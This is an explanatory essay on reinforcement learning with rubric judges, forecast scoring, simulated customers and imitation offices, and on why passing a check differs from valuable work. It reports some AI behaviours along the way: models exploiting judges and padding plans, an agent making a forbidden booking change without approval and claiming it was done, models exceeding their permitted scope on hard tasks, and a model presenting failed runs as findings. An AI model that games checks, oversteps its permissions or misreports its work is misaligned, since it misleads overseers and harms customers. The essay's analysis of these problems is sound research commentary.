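Gunjal and colleagues used the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, for training and for testing on HealthBench, so their model may partly have learned to produce answers that this judge scores highly. They also found a smaller gain, of up to 7%, on a multiple-choice science test, which is harder to explain that way because the test has an answer key. No physicians graded the trained model's answers.

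People graded the results in two other experiments. For *Rubric Curriculum RL*, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories from the trained model and the original model. They preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time, which is close to GPT-5.2's figure, but they did not compare the trained model with one trained on an ordinary rubric.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model to write research plans. They used a language model to extract goals and rubrics from 6,872 published machine learning papers, and a fixed copy of the original model to grade the plans against the rubrics. Because model judges tend to favour long answers, they penalised plans over 750 words. Twenty-five experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 new goals, but nobody carried the plans out.

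The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time and gave them an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, up from 7.3. They considered 84% of the rubric items necessary for a good plan. But they found the trained model's plans less feasible in 64% of comparisons and less clear in 56%. One of the judge's criteria was cost and effort. The plans' scores on it improved when the judge graded them but worsened when a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, did.

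### What a judge needs

A judge is useful only if it can recognise better work than the model being trained usually produces, though it doesn't have to produce such work itself. Motwani and colleagues had a model write several stories and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 rated the chosen story above a single attempt more than half the time, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and the size of the model.

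A judge can also have information that the trained model lacks. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small judges can grade well if they have the official answer, and that the rest of the rubric adds little. Without the answer, the judge has to solve the problem itself, so its ability matters. Even a detailed rubric didn't help with essays. Six writers got almost identical scores, though their essays may have been about equally good.

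These advantages can shrink as the trained model improves. In the research-plan experiment, the judge's scores kept rising after about step 120, but scores from Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger model, no longer rose with them. Some later plans contained unnecessary detail that may have fooled the judge. Goel and colleagues therefore used the model from step 100. A developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to check the judge against and would need human experts instead.

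Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why mistakes about the best answers do the most damage. In a standard mathematical description of RL, training multiplies an answer's original probability by a factor proportional to

e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's score and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If β is 0.1, an answer that scores 0.9 gains 20 times as much as one that scores 0.6, since e³ is about 20. The trained model therefore produces mostly answers that the judge puts near the top, and it matters little how the judge ranks the bad ones.

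Ordinary rubrics are weakest among good answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the questions alone, then compared the resulting scores with GPT-4.1's own preferences. The scores picked the preferred answer in 66% of pairs from a weaker model but only 40% of pairs from a stronger one. (Ties counted as mistakes, which is why the figure can be below 50%.)

To improve the rubrics, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 two excellent answers and asked it for criteria that would distinguish them. In one medical case, two answers had tied until the rubric required urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Repeating this with varied answers raised the trained model's win rate against a stronger model from 22% to 34% on health questions and from 37% to 50% on finance. GPT-4.1 was again the judge, so these figures don't show whether a doctor or financial analyst would see the same improvement.

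### Agreement with experts

Model judges often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Researchers commonly measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa is stricter than the percentage of answers on which graders agree. Two graders who each pass 77% of answers at random will agree on about 65% of them, but their kappa will be close to 0.

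*PRBench* (2025), which covers law and finance, reports an average kappa of about 0.60 between GPT-4.1 and the experts, compared with 0.59 between two experts. *LexRubric* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.59 between an open model and three legal experts. In both papers, the judgments were about single criteria. A panel of leading models that graded research plans for Goel and colleagues had a kappa of only 0.30 with the experts' consensus.

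On HealthBench, agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranges from 55% to 75%, the same as between physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician grades and found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, mostly borderline ones. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Clearer questions would therefore reduce disagreement a little, but most of it remains unexplained.

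Matching experts on average doesn't make a model judge good enough for training, because consistent errors do much more harm there than random ones. If the judge consistently gives higher scores to longer or more confident answers, training will produce more of them.

### Known biases

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians and then rank all eight answers to each. An answer twice as long ranked 1.3 places higher on average. The models also favoured their own answers. To separate this from real differences in quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank it got from the other seven. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.2 places higher, and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own 2.9 places higher. The models didn't know which model had written each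 answer, and revealing the names slightly reduced the bias. Physicians haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't known how closely any of the rankings match expert opinion.

Precise criteria don't remove judges' bias toward their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check, such as containing no commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. Using a panel of different models as judges reduced the bias but didn't eliminate it.

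Self-preference matters most when a judge compares different models. In GRPO, every attempt in a group comes from the model in training, so a bonus that the judge gives all of them equally disappears when the program subtracts the group's average score. But if the judge scores a particular style higher, attempts in that style still get an advantage.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models to detect when a trained model is exploiting its judge. The panel applies the same rubric as the judge, so if its scores lag behind the judge's, the judge is scoring incorrectly. The panel can't detect when the rubric itself omits something important.

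### How much professional work can a rubric cover?

Optimists think rubrics could make it possible to train models with RL to do most professional work. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026) count rubrics and model judges as ways to verify work when estimating which jobs are learnable. They also cite a report that OpenAI expects the whole economy "to become a Reinforcement Learning Machine". Goel and colleagues suggest that rubrics could help train models for tasks ranging from planning a vacation to making high-stakes decisions, where real feedback is slow or hard to get.

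Sceptics reply that a rubric rewards only what someone can list. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work, suggests that experienced attorneys recognise analytical depth, persuasive force and strategic judgment but find them hard to spell out in advance. Comparing two documents can take these qualities into account, although it doesn't show a model what to improve. The attorneys could also compare two documents in about 40% of the time it took to mark them against a rubric.

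Graders can also apply the same rubric differently. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that experts who shared a rubric with written descriptions of each score still made different assumptions and set different thresholds. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked answers to a Polish legal exam after being given the criteria and the correct analysis. It gave higher marks than the examiners and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses they found. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer judges may do better.

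The two studies with human graders partly support the optimists. Graders found that training on rubrics improved stories and research plans, including in overall judgments that no single criterion captured. But both studies started with small models and compared them with the same models before training. Neither compared the trained model's work with an expert's, which is where sceptics expect rubrics to fall short.

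## Forecasts, simulations and artificial workplaces

For some open-ended work, a developer can check a model against an outcome instead of a rubric, which depends on somebody's opinion of good work. The outcome can be a real event, such as an election whose winner the model tried to predict. It can also come from a simulation. After a model handles a guest's request in an imitation hotel system, for example, a program can inspect the bookings.

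### Scoring a forecast

A useful forecast gives a probability, and a right-or-wrong reward is a poor way to train a model to estimate probabilities. A model that gets a reward of 1 whenever its top answer is right gets nothing extra for reporting uncertainty, so *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this kind of training will make models overconfident. Researchers mostly use the Brier score instead, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, so the reward is the negative of the score.

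The table shows the scores for an event whose true chance is 70%.

| Reported probability | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest report has the best average. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports r, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

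No forecaster can avoid the first part, which is 0.21 here. The second part is the penalty for reporting the wrong probability, and a report of 90% adds 0.04. On any one question, though, the overconfident 90% will probably score better than the honest 70%, because it does so whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. The honest report scores better only on average, so training needs a lot of questions.

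Training a model to forecast also requires a change to GRPO, whose original version divides each attempt's advantage by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and two attempts report 5% and 15%. If the event doesn't happen, the lower report scores better by 0.02. If it does happen, the higher report scores better by 0.18. The lower report scores better nine times as often but by a ninth as much, so on average training pushes the model neither up nor down from 10%. Dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size, so the more frequent one pushes the model towards 5%. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in real training runs. With the division, the model picked the most likely outcome about as often as without it, but its probabilities became too extreme.

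### Training on questions the world has answered

Waiting for events makes training slow, so most researchers use events that have already happened, but too recently for their outcomes to be in the model's training data. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a fairly small model this way on yes-or-no questions, with the Brier score as the reward.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, thought there were too few such questions and that they were too easy to get right by luck. They had language models write open-ended questions from news articles, such as who would be confirmed as prime minister of Ukraine by a certain date. The models wrote 745,000 questions from about 248,000 articles, and 52,183 of them passed the checks.

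The researchers spent most of their effort hiding the answers from the model. A live search engine can reveal them even with a date limit, because publishers update old articles and later events affect the ranking of results. The researchers therefore used frozen monthly snapshots of the news, and showed the model only articles from at least a month before the answer was known. They also used another model to remove hints from the questions. When they skipped this step, training made the forecasting model worse, possibly because it learned to look for the hints. Some hints probably remain. For example, a question about who will be confirmed by 17 July suggests that somebody will be.

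The Brier score alone didn't work well on these questions. In the version that Chandak and colleagues used, a model scores 0 if it gives its answer no chance of being right, and an average of only 0.0025 if it correctly gives its answer a 5% chance. The score therefore did little to encourage a search for better guesses. Rewarding only right answers made the model's probabilities less reliable, so the researchers combined the two rewards. Their finished model, with 8 billion parameters, matched much larger commercial models at forecasting events from May to August 2025.

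A model may have already read about some of its training events, a risk that the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) raises for resolved questions in general. Chandak and colleagues couldn't rule this out entirely, because they trained on events up to the month in which the original model came out. Ye and colleagues could, because all 1,028 of their training events came after their model's release. Their model also searched for news itself, in an archive that ended on the date of the forecast. It forecast most events on several dates, which gave 3,965 forecasting tasks.

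Training lowered the model's Brier score on later events from 0.731 to 0.626. (This version of the score adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, so the worst possible score is 2. Spreading the probability evenly scored 0.771.) To find out what had improved, the researchers gave other models the articles that the model had found before and after training. The articles found after training led to slightly better forecasts, but most of the gain came from estimating probabilities better from the same articles. Traders on Polymarket, the betting site that supplied the questions, still forecast much better than the trained model. On average, they gave the eventual outcome about one and a half times the probability that the model did, down from about twice before training.

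*FutureWorld* (2026) avoids leaks altogether by asking about events that haven't happened yet and giving the reward once they have. In one experiment, a model's forecasts improved over eight consecutive days of training. But a model can train daily only on questions whose answers are known soon. Training on past events has a similar limit, since a model released a year ago has only a year of unseen history to learn from. Neither method can reward the ten-year forecasts that someone opening a factory needs.

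### Models against expert forecasters

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. The institute notes that it last collected human forecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

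Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has a stake in the answer, but its objections are specific. The human forecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally do better in teams. The benchmark also shows forecasters the market price, and an earlier model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with it. Copying the price gets a good Brier score but adds no information beyond the price itself.

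Dominus (2026) tested whether any of 527 forecasters on the benchmark had done better than copying the market price. None reliably did, after the analysis accounted for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If a system matches superforecasters on these questions, that therefore doesn't show that either can improve on a market.

The forecasting site Metaculus has fresher human forecasts. It regularly enters a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is far too little to rule out luck. They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the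 Machines*, argued in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and now thinks they are close. In August, bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup. (de Neufville works with a company that makes one.)

Experts seem to have at most a small lead on questions that resolve within months. Training on resolved questions explains little of this progress, because Cassi's system mainly combines several models with a careful search for news. But the outcomes clearly show that the forecasts have improved, and no one can show the same for advice on strategy.

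### A good forecast doesn't settle what to do

A manager deciding whether to cut a price needs to know what would happen with the cut and without it, but can observe only one of those outcomes.

A model trained on past cases can predict accurately and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a phone company calls customers who have complained and asks them to stay. Many of them leave anyway, so a model trained on the records will correctly predict that customers who get a call are more likely to leave than other customers. A manager who took this as a reason to stop the calls might lose even more customers.

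The decision also depends on the stakes. Suppose a supplier has a 30% chance of delivering late and a backup costs $10,000. If a delay would cost $20,000, the expected loss is $6,000 and the backup isn't worth buying. If a delay would cost $100,000, the same forecast gives an expected loss of $30,000 and the backup is worth buying.

Someone also has to think of the right question. A Brier score doesn't measure this, because it only scores forecasts on questions that have been asked. Good Judgment complains that benchmark questions, such as whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are unlike the unfamiliar risks its clients ask about.

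### Simulated customers

A developer can answer both of the manager's questions with a simulation, by running it once with the price cut and once without. But someone has to decide how the simulated people behave. The simulated companies that models have run for 500 days include simulated customers and rivals, but researchers built these companies mainly as tests. ThinkingBox, a Microsoft project, also used simulated customers for training. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment in detail.

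ThinkingBox simulates the support desks of five invented organisations, including a hotel chain, a car insurer and a bank. Each has a written policy, a database and tools for reading and changing the records. A language model plays the customer. It starts with a fixed request and holds some facts back until the agent asks for them. It is instructed not to invent names, dates or numbers, and if it has no answer, it says it doesn't know. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one correct result. The agent fails if any change is missing, wrong or extra.

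In one task in *ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026), a traveller wants to switch a $1,450 booking from a suite to a cheaper room, which the hotel's policy allows only with a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded the difference and told the traveller that everything was done. The traveller would have been pleased, so a reward based on customer satisfaction would have encouraged the mistake.

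The test has 507 tasks, and each model attempted each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 66.5% of its attempts, but it passed all 20 attempts on only 47.5% of the tasks. Qwen3.8-27B passed 51.7% of its attempts and succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks. This makes it a good candidate for RL, which needs some successes to reinforce.

The researchers trained it on 187 other tasks. To choose them, they had the model try each candidate several times and dropped those it almost always or almost never solved. Each training step used 18 tasks with eight attempts at each, and a passing attempt scored 1. The best version came after 50 steps, or 7,200 attempts, not counting groups that the program discarded because every attempt had the same score. By comparison, R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million attempts.

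The trained model passed 60.8% of its attempts, up from 51.7% before training. GPT-6 Astra, a far more capable model overall, passed 58.3% without this training, but the margin of error is too wide to tell which is better at these tasks. Kundu and Milletari report that the number of tasks the model passed in all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. In the hotel task, the trained model no longer made the forbidden change in any attempt.

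These results don't measure everything a real support desk would care about. For 477 of the 507 tasks, the program checks only the database, so an agent that takes the right action and then tells the customer something false still passes. The researchers also dropped any task with more than one defensible outcome, so an agent has to know whether the policy allows a refund but never has to decide whether to make an exception for a loyal customer whose flight was cancelled.

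### The reward is only as good as the simulated people

Li and colleagues also checked whether their simulated customers kept to the script, and they mostly did. Two language models read 19,390 of the customers' replies and flagged 6.3% for an unsupported claim or a contradiction. Human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags in a sample, and they found nothing wrong in 60 replies that the models had passed.

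The rate of flags was 0.4% in the simulated customer's conversations with one agent and 24% with another. If some ways of asking lead the customer to make up a convenient booking number or confirm something it has no information about, an agent might learn to ask in those ways during training. Different language models played the customer in training and in the test, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from a quirk of one simulator. But both models came from OpenAI and had the same agreeable character.

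Unlike real customers, the simulated ones are designed never to misremember dates, change their minds or get angry, because this makes it easier to compare agents. An agent trained on them gets no practice at noticing that a customer has given the wrong date.

Other simulated people would cause similar problems. If a simulated patient mentioned chest pain in answer to any question, a model would learn to ask very few questions. If a simulated supplier always gave way after three refusals, the model would learn to refuse three times, even though a real supplier might walk out after the second.

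The same thing can happen in a simulated market. Suppose a shop buys an item for $5 and sells 100 a week at $10, for a profit of $500. The simulator assumes that each extra dollar on the price loses four sales. A model trained in it will settle on $20, the most profitable price under that assumption, at which the simulated shop sells 60 items and makes $900. If each extra dollar really loses eight sales, the real shop will sell only 20 items at $20 and make $300, which is $200 less than it made at the original price.

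### Imitation offices and the checks that go with them

Much office work happens inside software, which is easier to imitate than people. In *REAL*, Garg, Caples and colleagues copied 11 widely used websites for shopping, travel and other everyday purposes. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer support company, with more than 2,500 records of products, orders and the like. They report that a model trained in this simulation also improved at tasks outside it. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data, so independent confirmation would be welcome.

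Quality seems to matter more than quantity. When researchers at Microsoft trained an agent on copies of the same websites, shallow copies made it worse and detailed copies made it better. Practice with awkward controls, such as date pickers, also helped it on kinds of site it had never seen in training.

Every task in such an office needs its own check, and writing thousands of them by hand is expensive. *UI-Mate* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes how language models can write them instead. One model sets up the files and applications and produces a reference solution. Another writes the check from the task description, without seeing how the first model reached the solution. The check must fail on the starting state, because otherwise the agent would earn the reward for doing nothing. It must also pass on the reference solution, because otherwise the agent might have no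 way to earn the reward.

A bad check can easily satisfy this rule. Suppose the task is to turn a sales spreadsheet into a PDF report with a chart, and the check only tests whether a file called "report.pdf" exists. The check fails at the start, when there is no such file, and passes on the reference solution. But it would also pass a blank page with the right name and fail an excellent report called "Sales report.pdf". The rule tests the check on only two states of the computer, and an agent can produce many others. If the task description is ambiguous, the reference solution and the check may also be based on the same misreading.

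The tests in SWE-bench and its successor also fail on the old code and pass on the human fix, as the rule requires, yet OpenAI's audits found serious faults in many of them. *UI-Mate* therefore adds two tests. The first alters a correct result so that it is plausible but wrong, and the check should reject it. The second constructs a different kind of correct result, which the check should accept. In the example, the wrong result could be the blank page and the correct one the report with another name. *UI-Mate* also examines real attempts for shortcuts and repairs the faulty tasks. These steps make mistakes rarer, but the check is still tested only against errors that a person or model thought to try.

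### Who builds the environments

AI companies buy many of their environments from other firms. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 firms selling them, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Some hire developers overseas to copy the look of sites such as DoorDash. These copies usually cost $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds. Other firms imitate workplace programs such as Slack and Salesforce, and combine them so that, for example, a colleague can message halfway through a coding job to ask for a change.

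Software engineers build the environment, but members of the relevant profession usually design the tasks. Firms such as Surge and Mercor recruit accountants, doctors and lawyers to write tasks and solutions and to specify what should earn a reward. SemiAnalysis put Surge's revenue at close to $1 billion a year, so the experts' time may well cost more than the imitation websites.

Anthropic worked with more than a dozen environment firms, probably so that competition would bring prices down. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall, and was building its own team. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail, so it doesn't need to copy them. It can also see how hundreds of millions of people use them, which would help it choose realistic tasks.

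Coding environments were in the greatest demand and are also the easiest to produce automatically. One public pipeline started with 450,000 past code changes and kept 21,336 that a program could turn into working tasks. No similar archive exists for a hotel's support desk, because companies don't publish their customer records. ThinkingBox's designers started from confidential cases and had to invent every customer and booking.

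### The sim-to-real gap

Robotics researchers use the term "sim-to-real gap" for the loss of performance between a simulation and the real setting. Lee uses this gap to explain why AI has changed programming and mathematics so much and other professions so little. The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk by simulating years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without any adjustment. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because the hammer, unlike the floor, moves as the robot uses it, and a small error in the simulated friction can produce a grip that fails in reality.

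Lee compares programming to walking because a programming language has exact rules, so code that works in training will work elsewhere. Likewise, a proof that Lean accepts in training is valid elsewhere. Lawyers, architects and salespeople have to deal with other people, who are even harder to simulate than a hammer. Lee therefore doubts the widespread expectation that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

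But programming also has a gap. METR's maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, yet coding agents transformed the profession. A gap may therefore matter less when someone can review the work and send it back, as programmers do, than when the agent has to get a conversation with a client right the first time.

The main reply to Lee is that better coding agents will make better simulations cheaply. Patel expected computer use to improve quickly for this reason. This is already happening in part, since language models write the code that sets up the imitation offices in *UI-Mate*. But the files that the models generated were shorter and more similar to one another than real ones, and sometimes contained placeholder text, so the researchers replaced them with real documents wherever they could.

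This reply is convincing for software, where a coding agent can keep correcting its copy against the original until the two behave alike. It is much weaker for simulations of people. Even with cheaper code, someone has to observe how many customers a shop loses by charging another dollar, or at what point a supplier walks out. A company with millions of recorded support calls could compare its simulated customers with real ones and correct the differences, but a lawyer negotiating an unusual merger has almost nothing to compare a simulated opponent with.

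## Passing a check and doing valuable work

A result passes when a verifier accepts it. It is valuable when someone who knew everything about it would still pay for it. Some code changes passed their tests, but METR's maintainers would have refused to merge them, so they were not valuable in this sense.

Four things can cause a difference between passing a check and doing valuable work. Suppose a restaurant orders a booking program, and the program passes the check if 100 test bookings produce 100 confirmations.

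| Cause | Example | Would a better check help? |
|---|---|---|
| The check omits something | The program takes bookings but leaks guests' phone numbers | Yes, if it tests for leaks |
| The task was specified wrongly | The owner asked for a limit of six guests, forgetting that staff can join tables | Only after the owner corrects the request |
| The model exploits the check | The program sends confirmations without reserving tables | Yes, until the model finds another weakness |
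| Nobody needs the result | The program works, but guests prefer to phone | No |

A model can exploit a check only where the check omits something. Training makes false confirmations more common because they raise the score, but it doesn't directly make the leak more or less common, since the leak doesn't affect the score.

### Why optimising harder can widen the gap

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a risk for companies that set targets for their programmers.

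Part of the effect comes from selection. Suppose a company has a model write many advertisements and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. Each score is the advertisement's true quality plus an unrelated error that varies just as much. The winner out of ten is on average about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical advertisement, and the judge overrates it by the same amount. With 1,000 advertisements, both figures rise to about 2.3, so generating more advertisements gets the company a better one but also makes the score exaggerate its quality more.

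Choosing from more candidates can also make the result worse. Suppose one advertisement in 1,000 is worthless but contains something that earns it the top score. If a company picks the highest-scoring advertisement from a batch of ten, there is a 1% chance that the batch contains one of these. For a batch of 1,000, the chance is 63%.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a similar problem among employees in 1991. In their model, a worker has two duties that compete for the same time, and the employer can measure only one of them. A bonus for the measured duty draws effort away from the other.

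For example, a programmer writes and checks features, but the company counts only how many are written. Writing and checking are each useless without the other, so suppose a day's work is worth $50 × hours of writing × hours of checking. The hours below are invented.

| Bonus per feature | Hours writing | Hours checking | Value of the day's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | $800 |
| Small | 6 | 3 | $900 |
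| Large | 9 | 1 | $450 |

The small bonus makes the programmer work longer without neglecting much, but the large one more than doubles the measured hours and nearly halves the value. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should pay less for one duty the harder the other is to measure, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best.

Reinforcement learning (RL) is more like paying a programmer a large bonus than a fixed wage. A programmer on a fixed wage may check the code out of pride, but RL adjusts a model only towards whatever scores well. Developers can do the equivalent of reducing the bonus by training for less time, as Goel and colleagues did when they kept the research-planning model from step 100. Training on tests can still encourage careful checking that isn't scored directly, if it helps the model pass more tests.

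### Exploiting a weak reward

A model can exploit a reward without intending to cheat. If an attempt earns a score it doesn't deserve, training makes similar attempts more likely. This happened in the arithmetic experiment where only 0.6% of the trained model's answers were right. The danger is greater on hard tasks, because if a model can't do the work, its honest attempts earn nothing and training reinforces only the attempts with undeserved scores.

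OpenAI measured a related behaviour in September 2026, when it gave models difficult or impossible tasks and recorded how often they went beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A model could overstep its permission without exploiting a reward, or exploit a reward without overstepping. Still, the result suggests that developers can greatly reduce a bad response to hard tasks once they have a test for it. But OpenAI designed the test and reported the result on its own model, and a model that never oversteps in this test might still do so elsewhere.

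### Work for a real employer

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of it. They were much further apart on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, which people graded by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, and none of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

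*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an earlier round in October with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a model's score is the share of an employee's rubric that its work satisfies, and that 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand over the task. The leaders in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, also averaged 65%.

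Models that score 65% may have met the easier criteria, and a person still has to find and fix every fault, so the score doesn't mean that 65% of the work is done. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to respond that 22% of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who checked only that the experiment ran and that the report had findings would have accepted the report.

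The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that required judgment. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered graphic even with many examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a simple one.

These results come from a few tasks at one employer, so the 17-point gap might have been smaller or larger with different tasks. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once models can do them, a finding that no model meets the standard on the rest understates how much of the job AI can do.

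### Freelance projects and professional tasks

OpenAI's GDPval covers a much wider range of work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations in large sectors of the US economy, and experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a variant that ranks models by Elo rating, as in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic has since replaced, scored 1861, more than 100 points ahead of Claude Fable 5. On a standard Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons, but it doesn't show how often a client would accept the winner's work.

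Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* directly measures whether a model's work would be accepted, using 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, including animations, floor plans, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

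When the index came out in 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 15.8%, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. These three models predate the ones in Epoch AI's tests, so current models would probably score higher. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or waiting months for a result.

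The researchers tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge that opened and inspected the files. They set its passing mark so that it accepted about 3% of the work from four older models, as the evaluators had. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, two to three times as much as people did. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so researchers could use it to track progress, but a client couldn't rely on it to decide whether to pay for the work.

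A judge can wrongly accept work because it looks good. In one project, the client wanted photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model it should have been based on was crude and malformed. To notice this, the judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect the geometry, which requires much the same skill as making it. Better AI models pass the check more often, but their work is also harder to check, because older models' work often looked amateurish enough to reject at a glance.

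Even acceptable work has to be worth its cost. The researchers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, while the freelancers' work cost $633 on average. It didn't reach the limit on most projects, so the actual cost was lower. But a client would also have to pay someone to pick out the one project in six that was good enough.

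Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the best models are already not worth their price for many tasks. They therefore criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design, biology and finance. That selection makes sense for tracking the value of the strongest models, but a high score would be weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

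### From more code to more software

Acceptance by a client or reviewer doesn't show that anyone uses the result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) follows more than 100,000 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub from the first step of production to the last. It compares programmers who adopted AI tools with similarly active programmers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone.

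| Measure of output | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do between stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from one stage and human effort at the next, which means extra code is a poor substitute for that effort.

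A simplified, single-stage version of their model shows what this implies. If code and human effort carry equal weight, and both start at 1, then

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and no amount of code can raise it much further. To get past that limit, a company has to put more people into the later stages or automate those stages too.

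Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen in all four since mid-2025, though only slightly in one. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of them, and a growing share of new apps doesn't reach even a modest audience. Many of these apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

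He and colleagues studied one software company in more detail. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and found that pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. They cautiously estimate that AI adoption accounts for a 46% increase and that wider changes over the period account for the rest.

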